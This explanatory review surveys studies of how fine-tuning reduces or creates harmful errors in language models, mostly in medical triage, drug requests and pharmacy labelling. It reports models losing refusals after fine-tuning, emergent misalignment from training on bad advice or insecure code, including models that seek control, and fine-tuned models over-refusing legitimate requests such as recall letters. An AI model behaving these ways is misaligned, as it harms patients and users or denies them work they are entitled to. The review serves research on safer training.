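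The failures that contractors found in the final filter were somewhat less serious than those found in the original. In the worst of ten examples for the original filter, one character tells another to look at his hand because "It's your only one!" In the worst example for the final filter, the new sentence only implies that a character's father has died. However, only one researcher rated how serious the examples were. Members of the team also still found examples with direct injuries when they used the tool, so the contractors' milder examples may partly reflect how they searched.

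Ziegler reviewed the project later that year in *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project*. The team had originally aimed to build a system that, as far as it could tell, never produced text describing an injury, but had not succeeded. It decided to work on simpler problems first, where it expected to learn faster.

Adversarial training can correct only the failures that someone finds, and a larger group of attackers with different methods might have found more. Rare behaviours that researchers planted in language models have survived later safety training.

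## When does fine-tuning reduce harmful errors?

Fine-tuning reduces harmful errors most reliably when the training examples contain the specific error, labelled with the right answer, and people later use the model on similar cases. Researchers have reported reductions in emergency triage, in requests for false information about drugs, and in pharmacy labelling. But in each case, a simpler change accounted for part of the improvement or could have matched part of it: a better prompt, a different input format, or rules that stopped the system from answering.

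### Triage of children

In the children's triage study by Aljohani and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B worked from short summaries of the records. Fine-tuning cut its dangerous downgrades of level-2 children from 11.4% of all cases (95% interval 8.5% to 15.1%) to 6.3% (4.2% to 9.3%). The paper gives no intervals, so these were calculated here from its percentages and sample size. The reduction could be anywhere from about 0.9 to 9.3 percentage points.

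These shares understate how often the model missed a high-risk child, because most of the children belonged at less urgent levels. The paper doesn't give the number of level-2 children, but there were at least 53, because one prompted model, MedGemma-27B, downgraded that many. Another, MedLLaMA2-7B, assigned level 1 or 2 to 288 children who belonged at levels 3 to 5, which leaves at most 65 at level 2. The fine-tuned Qwen therefore missed between 34% and 42% of the high-risk children, compared with between 62% and 75% before fine-tuning.

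The table converts some of the paper's percentages into numbers of children.

| Model | Input | Level-2 children rated less urgent | All children over-triaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, prompted | Summary | 40 | 109 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, prompted | Nurse's raw note | 19 | 188 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, fine-tuned | Summary | 22 | 44 |
| BERT, fine-tuned | Summary | 15 | 60 |
| GPT-4o, prompted | Summary | 8 | 174 |
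| MedLLaMA2-7B, prompted | Structured fields | 1 | 289 |

MedLLaMA2-7B had by far the lowest rate of dangerous errors, at 0.29%, but only because it rated 83% of the children as more urgent than they were. If a department followed its ratings, nearly every child would join the urgent queue, and children who needed urgent care would wait behind others who did not.

The two prompted Qwen rows show that the input format matters too. Given the nurse's raw note, prompted Qwen missed slightly fewer high-risk children than fine-tuned Qwen but over-triaged four times as many. Fine-tuning clearly made Qwen better at telling urgent children from the others, but compared with the raw-note version, the hospital would get fewer false alarms and about the same number of missed emergencies. A fine-tuned BERT did about as well as the fine-tuned Qwen, so these results don't show that the task needs a large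 modern model.

Of the models that were at all selective, GPT-4o missed the fewest high-risk children, but it depended on complete records. When the researchers removed the physical examination from the summaries, GPT-4o's misses rose from 8 to 36, while the fine-tuned Qwen's rose from 22 to 23. Without vital signs, GPT-4o missed 29 and Qwen 24. Real triage notes are often incomplete, so Qwen's steadier results may be the best argument for the fine-tuned model. However, chance could explain the remaining gaps between the two.

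The test was also easier than real triage. The researchers chose the test cases from about 10,000 well-documented records at a single hospital. They left out mental health cases, and they removed most of the sickest patients by leaving out children who went straight to a resuscitation room or whose ambulance had called ahead. The correct answers were the nurses' own ratings. Over-triage at level 3 routinely exceeds 25% at this hospital, so a model that learns to agree with the nurses also learns their mistakes. The best results came from the sixth and seventh of ten training stages. If the researchers picked those stages by their test scores, the figures are slightly too good.

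### Requests based on a false premise

A model can also cause harm by going along with a user's mistake. For example, Tylenol and acetaminophen are the same drug, so advising people to switch from one to the other because of side effects makes no sense. Chen, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *When helpfulness backfires*, asked five models to write a letter giving this kind of advice for each of 50 drugs. In earlier tests, the models had matched the brand and generic names almost perfectly, but GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini still wrote the letter every time, and Llama3-8B wrote it 47 times. Llama3-70B refused most often, in 21 of the 50 cases.

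These failures fall between harmful errors and harmful compliance. The model should refuse the request, but the user may be asking in good faith.

The researchers gave GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini the same requests with two added hints: that they could refuse, and that they should first recall how the two names were related. The three models' answers for 50 drug pairs, in both directions, made a training set of 300 examples. The researchers then fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini and Llama3-8B to give those answers without the hints. In effect, the models learned to respond as if the hints were in the prompt. Fine-tuning Llama3-8B took less than an hour and cost an estimated sum of under $10.

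The researchers tested both models on 100 requests about cancer drugs that were not in the training set.

| Model | Refused, before | Refused, after | Refused with the right reason, before | Refused with the right reason, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 12 | 100 | 5 | 79 |
| Llama3-8B | 30 | 99 | 0 | 70 |

The improvement carried over to singers, writers and places with two names, so the models had learned more than a list of drugs. However, every test still involved two names for the same thing. Scores on ten general and biomedical benchmarks hardly changed.

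Larger models didn't need fine-tuning. With both hints in the prompt, GPT-4 and GPT-4o refused and gave the right reason in 94% of cases, and Llama3-70B refused in 92%. GPT-4o-mini reached only 62%, so fine-tuning appears to have added more for the small models. Chen and colleagues note that the second hint is hard to use in practice because the prompt's writer must know in advance which fact the model should recall.

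The main drawback of fine-tuning was extra refusals. The researchers gave the fine-tuned models 20 reasonable requests, ten of them based on real drug safety recalls. GPT-4o-mini fulfilled 15 and Llama3-8B only 12. The researchers nevertheless conclude that fine-tuning did not cause over-refusal, because the models explained their refusals. A press release from the hospital group Mass General Brigham, *Large Language Models Prioritize Helpfulness Over Accuracy in Medical Contexts*, repeats this conclusion and supports it with the benchmark scores, which don't measure refusals of reasonable requests.

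Because only 20 requests were tested, GPT-4o-mini's true refusal rate could be between 11% and 47%, and Llama3-8B's between 22% and 61%. A model that refuses to write a pharmacist's letter warning patients about a real recall makes an omission error. Such refusals are unsurprising because all 300 training examples were illogical requests, so none showed the model fulfilling a valid one. Adding valid requests to the training data would be an obvious next step.

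### Training on wrong answers as well as right ones

Supervised fine-tuning shows a model only the answers it should give. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) also shows it an answer to avoid. For a prompt x with a preferred answer y⁺ and a rejected answer y⁻, the loss is

$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{P_\theta(y^+\mid x)}{P_0(y^+\mid x)} - \log\frac{P_\theta(y^-\mid x)}{P_0(y^-\mid x)}\right]\right)$$

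Here P₀ is the model before DPO starts, P_θ is the model during training, and σ is a function that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The constant β controls how much a given change in the probabilities affects the loss. At the start the two models are identical, so the bracket is zero and the loss is 0.69. With β set to 0.5, the loss falls to 0.41 if the preferred answer becomes twice as likely and the rejected answer becomes half as likely.

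Savage, Ma and colleagues compared supervised fine-tuning with DPO in *Fine-Tuning Methods for Large Language Models in Clinical Medicine* (2025) and found that the two methods had quite different effects. They trained two small open models, Llama3-8B and Mistral-7B (version 2), first with supervised fine-tuning and then with DPO. The table gives the F1 scores for their three classification tasks.

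| Task | Model | Prompted | Supervised | Supervised, then DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the patient have a urinary infection? | Llama3 | 0.63 | 0.98 | 0.95 |
| | Mistral | 0.73 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Is a patient's message urgent? | Llama3 | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.91 |
| | Mistral | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.85 |
| Should a doctor or an assistant reply? | Llama3 | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.74 |
| | Mistral | 0.49 | 0.52 | 0.66 |

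The paper's results section gives 0.58 instead of 0.52 for Mistral on the last task.

Supervised fine-tuning was enough for the infection task, which had a simple rule that the patient needed both white blood cells in the urine and urinary symptoms. Supervised fine-tuning did not help either model judge urgency, the task closest to emergency triage. DPO helped Llama3 judge urgency but did not help Mistral, and it needed two to four times as much computing time.

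Savage and colleagues suggest that supervised training teaches a model associations between words, while DPO, which contrasts right and wrong answers, lets it recognise more complex patterns. This may be true of diagnosis questions, where the training material included wrong diagnoses and DPO raised accuracy from 28% to 36% for Llama3 and from 33% to 40% for Mistral. The explanation is less convincing for urgency, which has only two labels. Making "urgent" more likely already makes "not urgent" less likely, so the rejected answer adds little information.

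F1 also can't show whether DPO reduced missed urgent messages or false alarms. The rejected answer was simply the wrong label, so the training treated the two mistakes alike. A developer could instead include more pairs whose rejected answer is a dangerous downgrade, but the researchers didn't test this. One physician labelled all the messages, and the researchers left out the ambiguous ones, where help with triage would probably matter most.

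### Pharmacy directions

The drug methotrexate can kill a patient who takes a weekly dose every day. Pharmacy technicians can introduce this kind of error when they rewrite a doctor's prescription as plain directions for the label. In *Large language models for preventing medication direction errors in online pharmacies*, Pais, Liu and colleagues (2024) describe MEDIC, a system they built to suggest these directions at Amazon Pharmacy.

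MEDIC first uses hand-written rules to expand abbreviations and correct the text. A fine-tuned DistilBERT, a small language model, then picks out the parts of the direction, such as the dose and frequency. Finally, software assembles the parts into a sentence and checks them against a drug database. If a check fails, for example because the frequency is missing or the verb for a tablet is "apply", MEDIC suggests nothing and the technician writes the directions.

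The researchers compared MEDIC with two other systems on 1,200 prescriptions. They fine-tuned T5, an older language model, on 1.5 million pairs of prescriptions and approved directions, and they gave an early version of Claude up to ten examples in the prompt. Reviewers counted near misses, the pharmacy term for suggestions with errors that a pharmacist would have had to send back. T5 produced 1.51 times as many as MEDIC (95% interval 1.03 to 2.31), and the best Claude set-up produced 4.38 times as many (3.13 to 6.64). For errors that pharmacists judged clinically severe, Claude's ratio to MEDIC was 5.87, while T5 and MEDIC did not differ significantly. In one error, Claude added an extra insulin dose at bedtime.

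MEDIC made fewer errors than T5 because its checks blocked its suggestions for about a fifth of the prescriptions. For every 100 errors MEDIC made, T5 would have made about 58 on the prescriptions MEDIC answered and about 93 on the fifth it didn't. A pharmacy might have had even fewer errors by using MEDIC's checks to decide when to answer and T5 to write the directions. T5's own confidence scores could not replace the checks, because they were misleadingly high on the difficult prescriptions.

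Comparing T5 with Claude is a fairer test of fine-tuning, since neither could decline to answer in this way. Claude made roughly three times as many errors as T5. But T5 needed a lot of training data. With 100 training pairs, its directions matched the approved ones less well than the output of the hand-written rules did, and it overtook Claude only with 10,000. The results for these different amounts of data use automatic measures of text similarity, which Pais and colleagues warn can give a high score to "every 12 hours" when the right answer is "every 4 hours".

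Singhal, Azizi and colleagues (2023) developed Med-PaLM, Google's first specialist medical model. In *Large language models encode clinical knowledge*, they noted that assessments of clinical knowledge typically relied on automated scores from limited benchmarks, and proposed a framework for people to evaluate the models' answers.

When Amazon Pharmacy used MEDIC in live work, near misses involving directions fell by 33% (95% interval 26% to 40%). The comparison was with an earlier system that combined rules and machine learning, so it measures the benefit of the whole product. Because it was a before-and-after comparison, other changes at the pharmacy could also have contributed.

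Later work has models review whole prescriptions. *Human-Level and Beyond* (2025) fine-tuned Qwen3-32B, an open model from the same year, on 2,457 prescription reviews with written reasoning. It reports a large improvement and suggests that carefully annotated data may matter as much as model size. Among the models it compared, Claude Sonnet versions raised fewer false alarms but missed more problems, while Grok-4 did the reverse.

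### Training models to refuse harmful requests

Fine-tuning can also reduce compliance with harmful requests. For *MedSafetyBench*, Han, Kumar and colleagues (2024) used GPT-4 and Llama 2 to generate 1,800 requests that violate the American Medical Association's ethical principles, such as asking how to pressure a patient into unnecessary surgery. They kept 900 for testing and paired the other 900 with refusals that GPT-4 wrote and the researchers checked.

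GPT-3.5 rated how fully each model complied with harmful requests, from 1 (refused) to 5 (complied). Before safety training, publicly available medical models averaged between 1.90 and 2.98 on the test requests GPT-4 wrote. The researchers fine-tuned three of them, Medalpaca-7b, Medalpaca-13b and Meditron-7b, on the 900 medical refusals. All three became less compliant and roughly kept their scores on medical exam questions. Training on medical refusals also made the models refuse more non-medical harmful requests. Training on non-medical refusals likewise reduced compliance with harmful medical requests.

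The training examples contain no wrong doses or missed diagnoses, so there is no reason to expect fewer harmful errors in the models' medical advice. Exam questions also can't show whether the models now refuse legitimate requests that sound alarming, a problem the drug-request training caused.

### Retrieval when the model lacks a fact

Some harmful errors happen because the model lacks a fact, such as whether a drug comes as a tablet or an injection. The usual alternative to fine-tuning in such cases is retrieval-augmented generation, in which software finds relevant passages in a collection of documents and adds them to the prompt. Staff can then update a guideline by replacing the document, without retraining the model.

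In the pharmacy study, Pais and colleagues gave ChatGPT-4 and Gemini Pro some difficult prescriptions in December 2023, and both models wrongly assumed that certain drugs were tablets or capsules. Adding details from the drug database to the prompts improved the answers, but both models still failed on some complex prescriptions.

*Large Language Model–Generated Patient Instructions for Prescriptions in Primary Health Care* reports a blinded comparison, by 62 health professionals, of medication instructions from different models. Llama3.1-8B had a median score of 66.5 on its own and 79.9 with access to patient leaflets, but the difference was not statistically significant. ChatGPT-4.0 scored 88.4 without the leaflets. The study did not include a fine-tuned model.

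For triage, retrieval reduced some errors but increased others. Aljohani and colleagues added passages from the Emergency Severity Index handbook to the prompts. GPT-4o's total errors fell from 57% to 48%, but it missed 14 high-risk children instead of 8. The fine-tuned Qwen missed 15 instead of 22, but its total errors rose from 26% to 66%, mostly because it over-triaged 61% of the children. The handbook contains general rules, but the hard part of triage is applying them to a particular child. The fine-tuned model had also learned to work from a short summary, so the added passages made its input quite different from its training data.

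### What the successful cases have in common

In the successful cases, the training data included examples of the error that the developers wanted to prevent. All 300 examples in the drug-request study paired a false premise with a correction. Training on general medical text is much less targeted. *Medical Fine-Tuning Reshapes, Not Reduces, Patient-Facing AI Risk* (2026) compared three medical models with similar general ones, using language models as judges. On a risk scale from 0 to 5, all six averaged between 1.24 and 1.43, with no clear difference between the medical and general models, but the types of risk differed. Two of the medical models, trained further on biomedical text, gave less risky advice about doses but were more often overconfident. Med42, trained on clinical instructions, also gave less risky advice about doses, without becoming more overconfident.

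The number of examples needed for fine-tuning depends on what the model has already learned. Three hundred were enough for the drug requests because the models had already learned that the names were equivalent and only needed training to act on it. Triage took far more examples. When Aljohani and colleagues used only the 245 handbook cases, Qwen still over-triaged 37% of the children. With 2,000 of the hospital's own records, it disagreed with the nurses in 42% of cases, and with 10,000 in 36%. Disagreement fell to 26% only after several further stages of about 11,700 records each.

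A large training set can still contain too few examples of the dangerous cases, as the air traffic control results on missing conditions suggest. Models trained on labelled examples also did badly on emergencies in *Few-Shot Large Language Models for Actionable Triage Categorization of Online Patient Inquiries* (2026). They placed 27% to 31% of cases at least two levels too low, which matches 7 or 8 of the 26 emergencies. The four leading prompted models made no errors of this size, though with only 26 emergencies their true rate could be as high as about 11%. The trained models did no better in a "balanced" setting, which presumably gave rare classes more weight.

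Few of the successful studies weighted dangerous errors more heavily than others. Aljohani and colleagues' fine-tuned Qwen rated the urgency of 13.4% of children too low and 12.5% too high. A hospital that considers under-triage worse could shift this balance by lowering the decision threshold for more urgent ratings.

Developers can also measure which errors a model already treats as worse. *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models* (2026) does this for emergency referrals by comparing a model's risk estimates with its decisions. If a model recommends emergency care once its risk estimate reaches 10%, it treats a missed emergency as nine times as bad as an unnecessary visit. The same method could show whether fine-tuning has made a model more or less cautious.

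Improvements from fine-tuning are also easy to lose if people use the model differently from how it was trained. Aljohani and colleagues had several copies of the fine-tuned Qwen vote on how urgent each child's case was. The copies were told to take different roles, one of which was to put safety first. Ties went to the more urgent level, but the number of high-risk children missed still rose from 22 to 36. When two out of three copies rated a child too low, they outvoted the cautious one, and none of the copies had been trained to answer in a role.

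A reported benefit of fine-tuning may shrink when the prompted model gets a better prompt. *Importance of Prompt Optimisation for Error Detection in Medical Notes* (2026) reports that optimising the prompts improved error detection with both GPT-5 and Qwen3. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) tested whether GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash would repeat a clinician's harmful suggestion about what to do next. The models repeated such suggestions less often when told that the clinician was inexperienced or unsure, and they kept the benefit of good suggestions from experts. But the choice of model had the largest effect on the remaining risk, and prompting alone may not stop the most vulnerable models from repeating the most dangerous suggestions.

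## When does fine-tuning create harmful errors?

Fine-tuning can add dangerous errors that the prompted model didn't make. A model trained on new facts may start getting old ones wrong, and a fine-tuned model can do worse than its zero-shot version on inputs unlike its training data. Training on wrong answers in one subject can also lead to harmful answers in others. Fine-tuning often makes models refuse less, which increases compliance with harmful requests but doesn't necessarily make answers to legitimate questions worse.

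### New facts

Developers sometimes fine-tune a model to teach it facts, such as the details of a new drug. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested how this affects what the model already knows. They used PaLM 2-S, a Google model from 2023, and factual questions with short answers, such as where a town is. They asked each question with ten few-shot prompts and collected 17 answers per prompt. If all 170 answers were wrong, they classed the fact as unknown to the model, as they did for 36% of the facts.

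They then fine-tuned the model on sets of facts and tested it on different ones. The table shows the percentage of test questions it answered correctly at the point in training with the best results (5 to 10 passes through the data) and after 50 passes.

| Facts in the training data | All questions, best point | All questions, 50 passes | Well-known facts, best point | Well-known facts, 50 passes |
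|---|---|---|---|---|
| All unknown | 37.5 | 25.8 | 95.6 | 55.8 |
| Natural mix | 43.5 | 41.8 | 98.0 | 95.5 |
| All partly known | 43.6 | 43.2 | 98.4 | 97.5 |

The "well-known" facts are those the model reliably got right before fine-tuning. After long training on unknown facts alone, it got nearly half of the well-known ones wrong.

The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones, and the damage came only as it learned them. Gekhman and colleagues fitted a simple formula to the results:

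$$\text{accuracy} \approx 36.9 + 7.3\,k - 8.3\,u$$

Here k is the share of the training set made up of known facts that the model has learned to answer, and u is the same share for unknown facts. If half the training set is unknown facts and the model learns them all, accuracy falls by about 4 points.

One possible cause is that training a model on answers it has no basis for teaches it to guess. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* by teaching Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model, which countries various invented places were in. Some places had realistic names, such as "Bergadena", and others had random codes. If guessing were the problem, both kinds should reduce accuracy on real places equally. But after 10,000 invented facts, that accuracy had fallen by 10.3 points with realistic names and only 2.1 with codes. After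 a million, it had fallen by 39 points with realistic names and at most 4 with codes.

The results fit a different explanation, which is that similar names interfere with each other. In Kaplan and colleagues' simplified account, a training step on a new fact changes the score of an answer y to an old question by about

$$\eta \, c_y \,(k_{\text{new}} \cdot k_{\text{old}})$$

Here η is the size of the training step, c_y is how strongly the step pushes the model towards y, and k_new and k_old are the lists of numbers that represent the two names inside the model. Their product is large when the two lists are similar. Teaching the model that Bergadena is in Greece therefore also makes "Greece" a more likely answer for Milan. Many drug names look alike, so training on new drugs could plausibly cause the same kind of confusion, but the researchers didn't test this.

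When the training set contained real facts, half of them unknown to the model, accuracy on other well-known facts peaked at 93% and then fell by about 15 points. It didn't fall when the training set contained only known facts. The effect was smaller with ordinary training data, where accuracy on known facts fell from 82.0% to 79.5% after fine-tuning on 15,000 general instructions. *Stick to What You Know* (2026) cites other controlled studies that found the problem in both long and short answers.

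Gekhman and colleagues found that stopping training early or removing the unknown facts avoided most of the damage. If the model has to learn the new facts, Kaplan and colleagues recommend self-distillation, which saves a copy of the model early in training and then penalises the model when its output probabilities move away from the copy's. This reduced the 15-point drop to about 2 points, and the model learned the new facts almost as well. LoRA gave little protection at any of the ranks they tried.

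Fine-tuning may not teach new facts reliably. In *Evaluating Hallucinations in Domain-Adapted Large Language Models* (2026), a fine-tuned model answered up to 80% of questions correctly when they resembled its training data, but recalled nothing about newly introduced entities with uncommon names. Retrieval avoids this problem by putting the facts in the prompt.

These experiments used mostly harmless general knowledge, so they show that fine-tuning can cause false statements but not how often those would hurt someone.

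### Unfamiliar inputs

In the seizure study, the fine-tuned model did worse than the prompted one on notes from doctors outside the training set, but the two were different models. *Towards Reliable Multilingual LLMs-as-a-Judge* (Zubiaga, Soroa and Agerri, 2026) tested the same models before and after fine-tuning. The task was to grade written answers from 1 to 5 against a marking guide. For both the training data and the first test, a language model wrote answers meant to deserve particular scores. For the second test, people had graded the answers.

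The table shows how closely the model's scores in English correlated with the reference scores, where 1 is perfect agreement. Latxa is a version of Llama 3.1 adapted to Basque.

| Model | Test | Zero-shot | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latxa 8B | Like the training data | 0.526 | 0.841 |
| Latxa 8B | Graded by people | 0.301 | 0.393 |
| Latxa 70B | Like the training data | 0.803 | 0.900 |
| Latxa 70B | Graded by people | 0.594 | 0.440 |

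Fine-tuning made the large model better on the familiar test and worse on the unfamiliar one, where its typical error rose from about 1.2 points to 1.7. The correlation also fell in Spanish and Basque. The small model improved on both tests but was still well below the large model's zero-shot result. Zubiaga and colleagues suggest that the small model lacked the knowledge to do the task without training, whereas the large one already did it fairly well, so training had more room to make it worse. The best result on the unfamiliar test was 0.684, from a prompted GPT-5.2.

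The size of the drop is uncertain because another table in the paper lists the large model's zero-shot correlation as 0.524 instead of 0.594, which would roughly halve the drop. The second test also differed in who set the scores, so part of the drop may come from different marking standards.

With each pass through the training data, the large model gave more answers the top score. If a hospital used such a model to screen medical advice, more bad advice would pass. The model also agreed less with people about whether answers were harmless. The researchers link this to earlier findings that fine-tuning makes models less safe, but those findings concern a different failure, in which models comply with harmful requests. Here the model became worse at judging other systems' answers.

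A toy model shows how training can cause errors on inputs outside the training data. Its output is v × b₁ for familiar inputs, which are in the training data, and v × b₂ for unfamiliar ones. The early parts of the network, b₁ and b₂, respond to different inputs, and both share the final part, v. All three start at 1. The correct output is 2 for familiar inputs and 1 for unfamiliar ones. Training raises v and b₁ together until each is about 1.41, since 1.41 × 1.41 is about 2. It doesn't change b₂, because no training example uses it. The output for unfamiliar inputs therefore rises from the correct value of 1 to about 1.41.

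A developer can check for this by running the zero-shot and fine-tuned versions on cases from a source that supplied no training data. If the fine-tuned version does worse, the system could send unfamiliar cases to the zero-shot version, provided it can recognise them.

### Lost refusals

General-purpose models usually learn during their general training to refuse dangerous requests. Fine-tuning can make them less likely to refuse, even when the new data is harmless. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier study in which Qi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-2-7b-Chat on ordinary instructions. On average, both models gave more harmful responses afterwards.

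In *Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs*, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026) measured how this changes as training continues. They fine-tuned three open 2024 models on school mathematics or database code. The table gives the percentage of malicious requests that each model fulfilled.

| Model | Training data | Before | 5 passes | 10 passes | 20 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Mathematics | 1.5 | 7.6 | 9.4 | 14.5 |
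| Llama-3.1-8B | Code | 1.5 | 28.5 | 36.4 | 45.0 |
| Mistral-7B | Mathematics | 23.6 | 29.4 | 34.5 | 42.0 |
| Mistral-7B | Code | 23.6 | 34.5 | 41.3 | 62.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Mathematics | 12.1 | 14.5 | 19.3 | 31.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Code | 12.1 | 27.0 | 39.4 | 52.8 |

Another table in the paper gives 21.8% instead of 27.0% for Qwen after five passes on code. Zhang and colleagues report that task accuracy kept rising while safety got worse. Llama's accuracy in mathematics, for example, rose from 76.7% to 84.9% after five passes, so a developer who watched only task accuracy would see a reason to continue training.

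The researchers explain the loss by comparing two gradients. A gradient is a list showing how a small change in each weight would affect a loss. If g_task is the gradient for the task and g_refusal is the gradient for refusing harmful requests, a training step of size η on the task changes the refusal loss by about

$$-\eta \; g_{\text{task}} \cdot g_{\text{refusal}}$$

When the product of the two gradients is negative, training that improves the model at the task also makes it less likely to refuse. Zhang and colleagues found that the product was negative for most training steps, even with mathematics and code.

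When Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned a model on answers it had written itself, its compliance with unsafe requests rose much less than when they used answers written by people. The increase therefore seems to come mainly from content or style that is new to the model, rather than from training itself.

Fine-tuning a model for specialised work doesn't always make it refuse far fewer harmful requests. In *Trustworthiness Costs of Domain Adaptation in Small Language Models*, Paramkusham (2026) fine-tuned three models of 1 to 3 billion parameters on healthcare, legal or financial data and gave them 200 harmful requests. One model, TinyLlama, refused none of the requests even before fine-tuning. For the other two, the share of requests they didn't refuse rose by an average of 3.3 percentage points. The largest increase was for Gemma-2 2B after healthcare training, from 1.5% to 11.8%.

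Paramkusham also used TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods and so comes closer to measuring harmful errors. Gemma's score fell by 5.6 to 6.9 points after healthcare or financial training, while Llama 3.2 1B's rose by about 2 points after legal or financial training. Llama's refusals fell slightly in most cases where its truthfulness improved, so neither measure can substitute for the other.

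Small details of a test can change its result. An earlier version of Paramkusham's paper reported that Llama had stopped refusing most harmful requests after legal training. The software that detected refusals looked for phrases such as "I can't" but didn't recognise curly apostrophes. Correcting this lowered the non-refusal rate from 70.2% to 10.2%. The corrected figure still counts irrelevant answers as non-refusals, so it doesn't measure how many answers were harmful.

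Chance in training also affects how often a fine-tuned model complies with unsafe requests. Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B five times on the same data with the same settings, changing only the random seed, which determines details such as the order of the examples. After four passes through the data, the five resulting models fulfilled between 73% and 82% of 440 unsafe requests. Researchers who train each model only once could mistake a difference of this size for the effect of a safety method.

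Adding safety data doesn't always help either. When Paramkusham mixed general preference data into the training, non-refusals by the two safety-trained models rose by another 9.6 points on average. Most of the preferred answers in that data were helpful replies, so they may have taught the models to comply.

Zhang and colleagues had more success by removing the part of each training step that conflicts with refusing. After five passes of training on code, Llama fulfilled none of the malicious requests, compared with 28.5% after ordinary training, and its task score was almost the same. Mistral fulfilled 1.8% after mathematics training, compared with 23.6% before any fine-tuning. Since the models refused more than they originally had, they may also refuse legitimate requests more often.

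### Bad data in one subject

Training on wrong answers in one subject can make a model give harmful answers in unrelated ones. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. Many of these answers are to legitimate questions, so they are harmful errors rather than harmful compliance. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) also distinguishes emergent misalignment from a loss of refusals.

The first known case of fine-tuning causing broad misalignment involved GPT-4o, fine-tuned on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on incorrect advice about health, law, personal finance, car maintenance and other subjects. Each set of incorrect advice caused more broad misalignment than insecure code did. Subtly wrong answers, which people checking the data are most likely to miss, had a slightly larger effect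 than obviously wrong ones.

Fine-tuning does more damage when the training data contains wrong answers. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) reports that harmless versions of the same datasets don't cause comparable misalignment. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* includes this comparison in its tests, and also measures each model before and after training to avoid attributing existing behaviour to fine-tuning.

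The rate of misalignment depends heavily on what else is in the training data. *Activation Oracles* (2025) fine-tuned two open models, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-2-9B, separately on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and encouragement to take up extreme sports. Half of each training set was ordinary conversation. Only Qwen trained on financial advice became significantly misaligned, at a rate of 18% (±8 points). The other five models, including both trained on medical advice, showed almost no misalignment on unrelated questions, which the paper attributes to the ordinary conversations.

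If so, a hospital whose records contain occasional mistakes is probably at little risk from this effect, because half the data in that experiment was bad advice. The model could still learn to repeat those mistakes on similar patients, and adding ordinary conversation to the training data wouldn't correct them.

Researchers disagree about why the effect spreads. One theory is that the model learns to play a character who gives bad advice, then stays in character on other subjects. Similarly, models fine-tuned on facts from a particular century later reason as if they lived in it. But a single "evil" character can't easily explain all the results, because fine-tuning on insecure code tends to produce models that seek control or violate privacy, whereas fine-tuning on wrong advice tends to produce directly harmful recommendations.

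Besides mixing in ordinary data, developers could look for the training examples that contribute most to the effect. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* explores this approach. It also cites earlier work in which no method fully stopped the bad behaviour from spreading to other subjects while keeping it in the original one. A hospital wouldn't want to keep that behaviour, so correcting or removing the bad examples is more direct.

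### Limiting how many safety examples get worse

Many methods for preserving refusals use a set of safety examples, each a risky request with a safe answer, and try to keep the model's average loss on them low. An average can hide serious failures. If the loss rises by 1.0 on 10 of 100 safety examples and stays the same on the others, the average rises by only 0.1, but each of those 10 safe answers becomes only 37% as likely as before.

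Entesari and Fazlyab (2026), in *Beyond Average Safety*, propose limiting the share of examples that get worse by more than a set amount. This is called a chance constraint:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\{\Delta\ell_i(\theta) > \tau\} \le \alpha$$

Here n is the number of safety examples, and Δℓ_i is how much the loss on example i has risen since fine-tuning on the task began. The indicator **1** is 1 if that rise exceeds τ and 0 otherwise. The researchers set τ to 0.1 and α to 5%, so at most 5% of the safe answers may become more than about 10% less likely. The model in the example above would break this limit.

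Training can't work with a count directly, because a small change in the weights usually leaves it the same. Entesari and Fazlyab therefore replace each 0 or 1 with a value that is never smaller:

$$\max(1 + \beta(\Delta\ell_i - \tau),\, 0)$$

At each training step, the software checks whether the ordinary update would respect the limit. If not, it makes the smallest correction that would.

In the main experiments, β is 10 and β × τ is 1, so the replacement simplifies to 10 × Δℓ_i for examples that got worse and 0 for the rest. The constraint then requires the average rise to be at most 0.005, counting improvements as zero. This enforces the 5% limit, because if Δℓ_i were over 0.1 for more than 5% of the examples, they alone would push the average above 0.005. But it is still a limit on an average, though a very strict one in which improvements on some examples can't offset harm to others.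 The experiments therefore can't show that limiting the share of failures works better than strictly limiting the average.

The researchers first trained three open models on 5,000 safe answers. They then fine-tuned the models to judge sentiment, sort news by topic or solve school mathematics problems. To make the test hard, they made half of the fine-tuning examples harmful requests with harmful answers. The table gives the percentage of 700 new harmful requests that received an answer classified as harmful by the grading software, along with accuracy on the task. "Before" means after the safety training but before fine-tuning on the task.

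| Model | Task | Harmful, before | Harmful, ordinary | Harmful, constrained | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, constrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3.5-4B | Sentiment | 35.0 | 54.6 | 34.0 | 97.3 | 95.7 |
| | News | 35.0 | 54.5 | 34.0 | 89.0 | 92.7 |
| | Mathematics | 35.0 | 63.7 | 36.0 | 63.3 | 26.7 |
| Qwen-3.5-9B | Sentiment | 54.6 | 67.0 | 53.9 | 98.0 | 95.7 |
| | News | 54.6 | 67.2 | 53.6 | 90.3 | 90.2 |
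| | Mathematics | 54.6 | 68.1 | 54.8 | 30.0 | 32.5 |
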